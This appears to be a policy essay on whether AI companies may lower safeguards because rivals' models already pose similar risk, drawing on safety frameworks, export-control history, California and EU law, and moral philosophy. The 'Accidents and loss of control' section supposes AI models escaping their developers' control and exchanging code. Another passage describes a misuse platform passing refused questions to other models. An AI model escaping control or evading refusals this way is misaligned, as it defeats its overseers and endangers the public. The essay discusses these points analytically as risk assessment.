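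*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, some of which use other baselines. Magic, an AI developer, looks for at least a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws. Meta's thresholds include automated attacks that cost significantly less than the same services on the black market. If criminals use AI to offer cheaper services, that black-market price falls, and attacks using the next model have to undercut the lower price to meet the threshold.

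### From web search to rival models

The idea of marginal risk gained ground in AI policy during the debate about open-weight models. In early 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* how much risk such models add beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. They found that most research on misuse had not made this comparison, so it could not show whether open models had increased the risk. They did consider the added risk substantial for fake sexual images of real people.

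Their question already contained two baselines, web search and closed AI models. The gap between them was fairly narrow at the time but widened as models improved. Alaga and Chen (2025) named the two kinds of baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems and might include only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen reviewed companies' safety frameworks and found that the companies did not consistently specify which kind they meant.

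Even "without AI" can mean two things. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's safety framework, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. To reach it, AI progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to that progress. If the earlier rate multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by nine each year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one and multiply effective computing power by 81.

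Suppose that a chip shortage would have cut yearly progress to a factor of three, but AI tools kept it at its past level of nine. Progress has not sped up, yet on a logarithmic scale it is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count such a case as crossing the threshold, because a steady trend may continue without accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but using the past rate as the baseline would badly understate how much AI contributes to research.

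### The railway rule

European transport regulators use a comparison that sounds similar. Under the principle of GAMAB, a French acronym meaning "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art.

The rule works well partly because a new signalling system usually replaces an old one on the same line, so passengers face one system's risk at a time. A new AI model, by contrast, usually joins the models already on the market. The railway baseline is also the best existing system, so one careless operator does not lower the standard for everyone else. If every new system is at least as safe as that baseline, the risk per journey can only stay level or fall.

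If an AI company compares itself with its least careful rival, its baseline moves the other way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They find a partial precedent in biology. When several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes consider the risk from one more fairly low. But those laboratories, unlike most AI developers, work under strict regulatory oversight.

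### What the safety frameworks allow

The safety frameworks of at least six companies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Differences in their wording affect how far the companies could lower their safeguards.

| Company | How other tools or models count | Date of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may go ahead partly because rivals already pose similar risks, with extra disclosure and approval | July 2026 |
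| OpenAI | It may lower safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security | September 2025 |
| Meta | A model is critical only if the harmful scenario would not occur without it | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | It considers uplift beyond existing tools, including open-weight models | February 2025 |
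| Amazon | It looks for uplift beyond public research and existing tools | February 2025 |

Williams and colleagues collected the wording for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in October 2025, and those companies may have revised it since. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI was still applying its framework in August 2026, when it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

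OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets the most explicit conditions. OpenAI would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it allows a large drop. For example, a company with ten layers of protection could cut them to three and still have more than a rival with two.

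Meta's test is harder for a model to fail. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the harmful scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and either model would let a criminal group carry out an attack. If one model were unavailable, the group could use the other, so neither would be critical, although together they made the attack possible. It is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

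Amazon's wording is ambiguous in the way Alaga and Chen describe. Its example of an existing tool is internet search, which suggests a pre-AI baseline. But "existing tools" could also include AI models, and then the uplift needed to cross the threshold would grow with every release by a competitor.

### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic would have consulted the government first. From October 2024, the policy allowed this if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk.

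In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It stopped promising to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what competitors did, and it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi described the company as no longer bound "if someone else did it first", and argued that breaking promises others had relied on would make future cooperation harder.

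The current version is less permissive than those descriptions suggest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still commits to some protections whatever its competitors do, including its existing level of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause, without promising one.

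If Anthropic justifies a decision by arguing that its models add little to an already high industry-wide risk, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, both have to approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when the total risk is significant, even if its own contribution is limited. These rules make the argument easier for outsiders to examine, but they don't limit the total risk.

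The rules for highly capable models may soon matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on November 10 that it had met its threshold for faster AI research, based on what it expects from future models. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a lead applies only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. A competitor's progress could therefore end that obligation without making Anthropic's model any safer.

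### Checking a rival's model

To use one of these clauses properly, a company has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Companies struggle to judge the capability of even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, the only evidence might be published test results, which can exaggerate performance or may not be comparable.

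Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A developer may have removed dangerous material before training a model, or may keep its monitoring secret so that attackers cannot learn to avoid it. An outsider could see few filters and wrongly conclude that the model is unprotected. Companies can test each other's models by agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but a company under commercial pressure has a motive to interpret uncertain results in its own favour.

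Such mistakes can also spread. Suppose five companies each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has left a dangerous model unprotected. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Once that company lowers its safeguards in response, its own model is unprotected, and the next company to compare itself with its rivals can correctly conclude that such a model exists.

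### Three conditions for misuse

Even an accurate comparison does not show that lowering safeguards is harmless. Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Skilled attackers probably know which models will help them, but someone with little experience may try only the best-known chatbot and give up when it refuses. Companies rarely advertise their models' dangerous abilities, so such a person might never learn that an obscure competitor offers the same help. This protection is fragile, because thousands of people could learn which model to use from a single popular post or video.

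Switching between two chatbots that run in a browser is easy. Switching to an open-weight model can be harder. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest ones require substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so they think the risk from modified versions comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. A novice who could not run such a model would gain from weaker safeguards on an ordinary chatbot. But the novice would not need to run the model if someone else removed its safeguards and offered it through a website. The platform in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report switched models automatically for its users by passing rejected questions to other models.

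The third condition fails whenever two models are complements. Suppose an attack has two difficult parts. One model gives an attacker a 90% chance of completing the first part and a 10% chance of completing the second, while another model has the opposite strengths. An attacker who uses either model alone succeeds 9% of the time, but one who uses the better model for each part succeeds 81% of the time. The models would have the same average score on a test of the two parts, so a company could consider them equivalent and miss a ninefold increase in risk.

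Access to two identical models from different companies can also help an attacker more than access to one. If one company detects misuse and closes the attacker's account, the attacker can continue with the other. Splitting an attack across several companies may keep any of them from seeing enough to recognise it.

The already-available claim is therefore strongest for a skilled group that already runs an open-weight model as good as the new one at every part of the task, and weakest for novices who know only one or two chatbots. Many companies design their safeguards mainly to stop novices.

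### Accidents and loss of control

The existence of a worse chatbot does not protect someone who takes bad medical advice from a safer one, because that person was not looking for the most dangerous chatbot. Suppose a company has 10 million users and its model seriously harms one in a million, or 10 people. The company then lets its model become as harmful as a rival's, which seriously harms one in 100,000. The company's model now seriously harms 100 of its users, and the rival's users are no safer than before. Williams and colleagues make this point about medical advice, adverse mental health effects and assistance with suicide.

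Entering the market is different from lowering safeguards. If a new company draws all its users from a rival whose model is more harmful, the total number of accidents falls. Comparing the two models is fair in that case because people replace one with the other.

The risk of losing control of an AI model also tends to increase with each additional model. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models could interact unpredictably or exchange code, though this is more speculative. The models might also fail for the same reason, since developers use similar methods. If they always failed together, a second model would leave the chance at 1%, though the damage could still be greater.

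### Open-weight release

A company can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall copies of an open-weight one, so an open-weight release permanently raises the post-AI baseline. Even if the company later discovers that the model was more dangerous than it thought, its competitors can still point to the model as an existing tool.

Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, conclude that developers of open-weight models should respond to earlier signs of danger than developers of closed ones. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and share the altered copy, and even fine-tuning (further training) on harmless data can accidentally weaken those safeguards. The developer cannot monitor misuse or make users install a fix. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open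 release makes it worse than closed release.

They also describe benefits that a count of added harm would miss. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, hospitals can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and defenders can adapt a model without depending on a large company. A developer who relies on these benefits to justify a release should also count the harm that becomes possible once other companies lower their safeguards in response.

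### How small increases accumulate

Suppose companies release ten models in turn, and each raises the total risk by 20% from its level just before that release. After ten releases, the risk is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the original.

| Release | Risk compared with just before | Risk compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
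| 7 | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 1.2 times | 6.2 times |

If companies accepted any increase in risk below 25%, all ten releases would pass against the post-AI baseline, but only the first would pass against the original baseline. A company could also avoid such a limit by splitting a large increase across several releases. A model that raised the risk by 44% would fail, but the company could release a version that raised it by 20% and then an improved one that raised it by another 20%.

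Non-inferiority trials in medicine have the same problem. If a slightly worse drug passes and becomes the standard for the next trial, the small losses can add up over several trials and leave patients with a much worse drug, even though each drug was within its trial's allowed margin.

The Frontier Model Forum has called the equivalent problem in AI "risk creep", and Alaga and Chen warn that each model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. But risk may not accumulate. If each release raised the total by 20%, better defences could cancel the increase by cutting the new total by a sixth. The total could also fall as attackers abandoned older models whose methods no longer worked. The calculation assumes that neither happens, and comparisons with the latest model would not test that assumption.

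### A small share of a very large risk

Critics object that marginal risk lets every company excuse a total that nobody would accept. A deliberately extreme example shows how this can happen. Suppose three companies are each 80% likely to build an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and there is only a 10% chance that its system is safe enough to prevent disaster. The chance of catastrophe is

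*(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.3%*

With only two companies it is

*(1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%*

Each of the three companies could truthfully say that its withdrawal would reduce the danger by only 2.9 percentage points. If all three withdrew, the danger would fall by 89.3 points. The separate reductions add up to 8.6 points, less than a tenth of that, because most of the danger would remain if only one company withdrew.

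The result is different when each company's risk is small. If three companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97%, and removing one company cuts it to 1.99%, so by this measure each company is responsible for about a third of the risk. In these examples, a company's share looks negligible only when the total risk is enormous. A small marginal risk is therefore no evidence that the situation is safe, and it could be a sign that it is dangerous.

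Defenders of the concept can reply that it is meant to measure what one company's decision will change, not the total. A company that controls only its own model needs to know this, and 2.9 points is correct if the other two will continue whatever it does. But if they might also stop, or if having a third competitor makes them hurry, the calculation leaves out the most important effects of the decision. Whether a company is to blame for harm that others would have caused anyway is a separate moral question.

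### The companies' case

The companies mainly argue that one firm's restraint may protect nobody. If an unprotected model already gives attackers everything they need, a second company's filters inconvenience vaccine researchers and other honest users without stopping an attack. Google DeepMind similarly thinks that the value to society of some safety measures falls sharply unless the whole industry adopts them.

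Anthropic adds that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This could be true even if every company would prefer that all of them paused. A company can therefore agree with critics about the total risk and still refuse to stop alone.

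The argument is strongest when a company is deciding whether to pause, because it may lose its market position if it does. It gives less support to removing a filter that already works, because the company has already paid most of the cost of building it. The argument also depends on the company's prediction that its competitors will not follow its example.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about that. He argues that one company can lead others to improve by showing that responsible practices are possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He reports that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterwards. This is one executive's account, but if he is right, lowering a safeguard also makes competitors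 less likely to keep theirs. The marginal risk of lowering it would then be larger than the harm done with the company's own model.

Each view could be true of different measures. A competitor might copy a cheap monitoring system but refuse to join an expensive pause. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation to slow the most advanced work. If competitors had to meet the same requirements, a careful company would have less reason to fear falling behind a careless one.

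### Fixed baselines and a limit on the total

The simplest remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. Anthropic already does this for one threshold, which covers AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons. Its example is a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release in 2026 cannot make a model look safer.

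A fixed baseline becomes harder to test against over time. Researchers who want a group without modern AI have to find participants who have not learned from it and keep them away from search engines that use it to write answers. Other things also change, so someone comparing the present with 2023 might attribute to AI a rise in cyberattacks caused by a war, or a fall caused by better software.

Companies could report both baselines instead. In the invented laboratory-planning example, a company would report that novices solved eight times as many problems with its model as with a search engine, but no more than with an open-weight model. Readers could then see how much AI had changed the danger and how little this release added. Alaga and Chen recommend that companies at least make clear which baseline they use, and disclose more about the factors that affect risk.

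Disclosure alone would not stop the total from rising. Somebody also has to set a limit in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable meaning. The assessment also notes that an explicit limit would make any later weakening visible.

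A limit on the total risk would have to cover the whole industry. If the limit were three times the original risk in the example of ten releases, the first six releases would stay just within it and the seventh would exceed it. The seventh company could object that it was adding no more than the others had. A regulator could then require all the companies to strengthen their safeguards, but it would first need to measure the total. The companies' separate reports do not provide that measure. The regulator would also have little control over open-weight models already in circulation, so companies that could still reduce their risk might have to make up for those that could not.

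## Laws that ask whether an equivalent is already available

Export officials were judging claims that an equivalent was already available long before AI companies began making them. The United States and its allies had restricted sales of militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc since 1949. In 1977 Congress told the president to stop restricting goods that the bloc could freely get from other countries, unless national security required the restriction, according to *Export Controls* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Officials use the term "foreign availability" for cases where the bloc could get the goods elsewhere.

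The U.S. Congress's *Export Administration Act of 1979* turned the idea into a test. The Commerce Department could not require an export licence if other countries supplied enough comparable goods to make the licence ineffective. Congress replaced most of the act in 2018, but the regulations written under it were still on the books in June 2026. They are the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, and they set four criteria, all of which a claim has to meet:

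- The item is available in fact, meaning that the destination country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- The quantity is sufficient. For a country such as China, this means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to its military potential.
- The quality is comparable in function, technology, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

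Applying the criteria for quantity and quality requires first stating what the control is for. A hundred foreign machines might be enough for a few weapons laboratories but far too few for an industry.

### Who has to prove it

Anyone can file a claim, with evidence such as catalogues, sales receipts, samples or eyewitness reports. One piece of evidence is usually not enough to meet even one criterion, and the 1979 act ruled out relying on an applicant's "uncorroborated representations". The Bureau then gathers its own evidence, including intelligence, and the secretary of commerce decides, normally within four months.

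If the secretary finds foreign availability, the control ends unless the president overrides the finding on national security grounds. An override lasts six months, or 18 at most. During that time the government has to negotiate with the supplying country to cut off the supply, and if the talks fail, it has to lift the control.

The regulations also guard against small exceptions adding up. An exporter who has been refused a licence can claim foreign availability for a single shipment, but cannot use repeated claims to deliver a sufficient quantity. AI companies that compare each model only with the latest rival model have no similar safeguard.

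In practice the assessments were slow. By July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 and finished nine. Those nine took 16 months on average, although Congress had envisaged 90 days. Two of them ended a control, four found no foreign availability, and three concluded that the goods had never needed a licence. Commerce officials told GAO that the Defense Department often disputed draft findings that favoured exporters and had never opposed one that went against them. The licence requirement usually stayed in place while the departments argued.

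### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the US government treated most encryption as a weapon and generally allowed exports only with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Crowell (1997) estimated in *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell, Deputy Director, National Security Agency* that 250 workstations needed an average of 5.5 hours to find a 40-bit key and 41 years to find a 56-bit one. Officials feared that strong encryption would hide the messages of terrorists and hostile governments. Software companies answered that foreigners could already buy strong encryption elsewhere.

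The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, investigated this claim in 1995. Reinsch (1996), in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, told the Senate that American makers of general software, such as word processors, had few viable foreign competitors, though specialised security products faced competition. A press release reproduced in FAS's *PRD/NSC 48* says that NSA analysts studied 28 foreign products and found some less secure than advertised. The government also asked about 200 firms how the controls affected them. Only 36 replied, and Reinsch concluded that many companies could not or would not put a number on their losses.

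Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) produced the best-known evidence supporting the exporters in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They counted 805 products from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the average quality was comparable to that of American products. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group, provided some of the funding.

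The survey gave good evidence that strong encryption was available in fact, since the researchers had bought some foreign products through ordinary channels and downloaded many others. Its finding on average quality is less useful, because a buyer needs only one good product but may not be able to tell which one it is. Quantity is less of a constraint for software than for machines, because copies cost almost nothing and one sound foreign program could in principle have supplied every user in the world.

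Two years before the survey, Crowell had told Congress that encryption was widely available but not widely used. Most people lacked a trusted service to issue and verify keys, and serious users avoided free downloads. Hoffman and colleagues counted products rather than users, so their survey could not refute his claim. The difference matters because foreign products were a good substitute only for someone like a determined spy, who would look for a strong program. A careless criminal would use whatever came with the computer, and would therefore be protected if American companies built strong encryption into every email program.

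The government also changed the rules so that exporters could not win by proving that foreign equivalents existed. Before 1996 most encryption fell under the arms export law, which had no foreign availability test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In *Executive Order 13026*, Clinton (1996) prepared to move commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, where the test would have applied, and ordered that it not apply to those products. He determined that exports could do harm even if comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts about foreign availability could not be argued in public without revealing secrets. The claim about secrecy was convenient for the government, but it was plausible, because disclosing that the NSA could break a particular foreign product would have warned its users.

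The government loosened the controls anyway. In 1998 it allowed exports of 56-bit encryption to most countries. From January 2000, after a technical review, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to non-government users everywhere except in seven countries it considered sponsors of terrorism. A Senate bill would have allowed exports whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available, but Congress did not pass it. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the 1999 survey as "arguably" having led to changes. The government never formally conceded the point. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* repeated Clinton's determination and justified the new rules partly by the need to keep American industry in the lead.

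The controls had also helped to create the foreign alternatives. Hoffman and colleagues describe Brokat, a German company that broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and won half the European market. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold software that complemented American browsers limited to 40-bit encryption by giving their users 128-bit protection. The number of foreign products by 1999 was therefore partly a result of the controls. It could be evidence that the controls had become less useful, but not that they had achieved nothing in earlier years.

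### AI chips for China

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. People who want to relax the restrictions often argue that sales would add little, because the Chinese company Huawei supplies an alternative. Jensen Huang, who runs the American chipmaker Nvidia, made a broader version of this argument in April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he said that China already had enough computing power for the most advanced AI and could link four or ten times as many weaker chips, because energy there was effectively free. The argument matters in practice because the US government has, since January 2026, considered licences for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its newest.

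Huawei makes its chips in China, so they are available in fact from a non-US source. Smuggled Nvidia chips would not count because, according to GAO, the alternative must be free of US controls. Chips that Huawei has only announced would not count either. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people making claims about Chinese AI often mistake ambitions for achievements.

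Whether Chinese chips are of comparable quality depends on the task. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that, by Huawei's own figures, its Ascend 910C reaches 76% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. For training models, ChinaTalk rates the 910C slightly below the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

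The evidence favours Huawei more on running finished models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and that developers are beginning to train models on them. Claims about training are more disputed. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

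The case for sales is weakest on quantity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This compares only two sites, but the national estimates point the same way. Epoch AI expects all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia sells, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The main obstacle is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Cheap energy can make up for inefficient chips, as Huang suggested, but not for a shortage of chips.

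The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at about the same speed, so three million would roughly double the total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April. Its author trusts that estimate only to within a factor of ten. The chips would add about two-thirds to a later estimate of 4.6 million, which ServerNews attributes to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. By either estimate, most of the imported chips would add to Huawei's output instead of replacing it.

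Supporters of sales have a better argument if they apply the criterion as written, because it concerns China's military needs, not Nvidia's output. If the control is meant to stop the Chinese armed forces from using AI to analyse satellite images, the chips at one Huawei site may well be enough, which would make the control ineffective. If it is meant to slow the training of the most capable models, hardly any quantity would be enough, because each generation of models needs more chips. People who seem to disagree about Huawei may therefore actually disagree about the purpose of the control.

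They can also point to what Chinese buyers do. Under the regulations, evidence that a country is not trying to buy an item suggests that it has enough. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and a remark by Huang in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. But a government can refuse imports to build up its own industry even when chips are scarce. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers cannot meet domestic demand, and that data centres using their chips can get lower taxes and cheaper electricity. These incentives would probably be less necessary if buyers considered the chips equivalent.

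The Institute for Progress also estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for training, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Supporters of chip sales can conclude that chips matter less than people think. Opponents can reply that developers who have come this close with few chips would gain a great deal from more.

Some supporters make the argument suggested by Brokat's history, that restrictions push China to build its own industry while sales would keep it dependent on Nvidia. That could be a good reason to sell, but it conflicts with the claim that Huawei already supplies an equivalent, because Chinese companies would then have little reason to depend on Nvidia.

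### Public information in California's AI laws

California's legislature put a similar comparison into two AI safety bills. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with "critical harms" such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, but excluded harm from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the large models the bill covered. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It excludes risk from information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a general-purpose AI model.

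SB 1047 covered only models that took enormous computing power and more than $100 million to train, so a cheaper AI model could have counted as a public source. As cheap models improved, the exclusion would have covered more information. SB 53 avoids this by ruling out all general-purpose models as sources, which makes its test close to a pre-AI baseline. Web pages written by AI are a harder case, since the page is public but a model produced the text.

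SB 1047 referred to an ordinary person, so it took account of how easily people could find the information. To prove that the exclusion applied, a developer could have given ordinary people a search engine and counted how many found the answer. Novices with only the internet did very badly on the Virology Capabilities Test, so most of the test's answers would probably not have qualified. But the bill did not make clear whether "information" meant separate facts or a finished plan, so a developer could have argued that a plan assembled from 40 papers contained only facts an ordinary person could look up.

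That argument is harder to make under SB 53, because 40 scattered papers are not substantially similar in form to one set of instructions. A developer would need to point to a public document that resembles the model's answer. But the document does not have to be one that an ordinary person could find or understand, so an obscure paper in a specialist journal could be enough, even if almost every novice would need a chatbot to locate it.

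Neither exclusion fits step-by-step help well. If a chatbot works out why an experiment failed from a user's description, no public document is likely to contain that answer, so the developer should not be able to exclude it. Both exclusions also apply only to information, so a developer could not use them for a model that carries out a cyberattack itself. But where an exclusion does apply, it removes the risk from the definition however many more people use the information. The only test is whether the same material exists elsewhere, and the rest of the argument, that the model therefore adds no risk, is left unexamined.

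### Similarly safe models in the European code

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a company can skip some steps, such as bringing in independent evaluators, if its model as a whole is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

A company's reference model must have passed the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the code appeared. The company must also know enough about that model's design and safeguards, which rules out most competitors' closed models. The new model may score at most negligibly higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, and the company must not foresee any new way for the new model to cause serious harm.

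Requiring this for every benchmark is stricter than comparing averages and would catch the earlier example of two models with equal average scores but opposite strengths. A model that has skipped part of the assessment apparently cannot become the next reference, which limits how far small increases can add up. The weakest point is the exception for older models, which can serve as references without having passed the full assessment. Benchmarks also do not measure how much a model helps a novice, so equal scores are only indirect evidence of equal risk.

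The code's rules on theft rest more purely on the claim that an equivalent is already available. A company need not meet the security requirements for a model less capable than one anyone can download. This reasoning is sound for most thieves, since a group skilled enough to steal a model can presumably run an open-weight one. It could fail if the stolen model, though less capable overall, were better at one dangerous task.

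| Provision | What counts as the alternative | What would prove it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | A foreign product the buyer can get | Tests, samples, sales and production figures | Buyers who would use the American product but not look for a foreign one |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Public sources, including smaller AI models | A search by ordinary people | The work of assembling scattered facts |
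| SB 53 | Public sources other than general-purpose AI | A public document similar to the model's answer | How hard the document is to find and understand |
| EU code, similar models | A model that passed assessment or predates the code | Benchmark scores and a review of differences | How much the model helps novices |
| EU code, theft | A more capable downloadable model | A comparison of capabilities | Particular tasks at which the weaker model is better |

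### What informal claims would have to add

When Google told the New York Times that its chatbot's answers were publicly available, it relied on the judgement of its own biologists. Under the 1979 act, that would be an uncorroborated representation. To meet the act's export standard, Google would have to name the public sources, show that the people of concern could get and use them, and let somebody else decide whether they were equivalent. SB 53 is closer to Google's informal approach, because developers apply its exclusion themselves when they assess their own risks.

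Export officials also have to consider that foreign availability can change. They can reopen a finding if a foreign supply appears or disappears, and a president who keeps a control despite foreign availability has to try to end that availability. An AI company that points to a rival's unprotected model usually takes on no similar duty. For example, OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards do not include trying to persuade the rival to raise its own.

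A full inquiry of this kind would be too slow for most AI models, because new models often appear within weeks of each other and the export assessments of the 1980s took more than a year on average. Regulators could shorten the inquiry by requiring the developer to submit its evidence before release. They would also have to decide whether the developer can release the model during the inquiry. Exporters usually had to wait for a licence while officials investigated, whereas AI companies can usually release a model before anyone outside the company has checked their claim that an equivalent is already available.

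## Does making no difference remove responsibility?

Suppose that someone does check a company's claim and finds it correct. Attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere, and the new model will not add a single victim. The company will probably conclude that there is no reason against supplying the model, but that conclusion needs more than the finding. The full argument is:

1. Supplying the model leaves the total harm unchanged.
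2. A harm counts as a reason against an act only if there would be less of it without the act.
3. Nothing apart from harm counts against supplying the model.

*Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) describes similar reasoning as the inefficacy argument. According to this argument, if an act makes no difference to the outcome, nobody has an "outcome-related" reason to refrain from it. This conclusion is narrower than the one the company wants, because some reasons don't depend on outcomes. A company that has promised a government to keep a safeguard has a reason to keep it even if removing it would hurt nobody. Most of the philosophical debate, however, is about whether a harm can count against an act that did not increase it.

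### Two fatal doses

Two people independently put a fatal dose of poison in a man's coffee, and he dies. This is called overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the same outcome. If either person had not poisoned him, the other's dose would still have killed him. So if people are responsible only for harm that their own acts add, neither poisoner is responsible for the man's death, even though he would be alive if neither had poisoned him.

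In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses the case of two gunmen to discuss the same problem. He accepts that neither gunman, considered alone, harms the victim, because the victim would have been no better off without that gunman's shot. But he denies that this makes the shooting innocent, arguing that an act can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that jointly harm someone.

Without a limit, the rule would also hold Fred Astaire responsible, since the victim would have lived if he and the two gunmen had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is the two gunmen. By the same rule, two companies that independently release equally dangerous models are both responsible for an attack that either model would have made possible.

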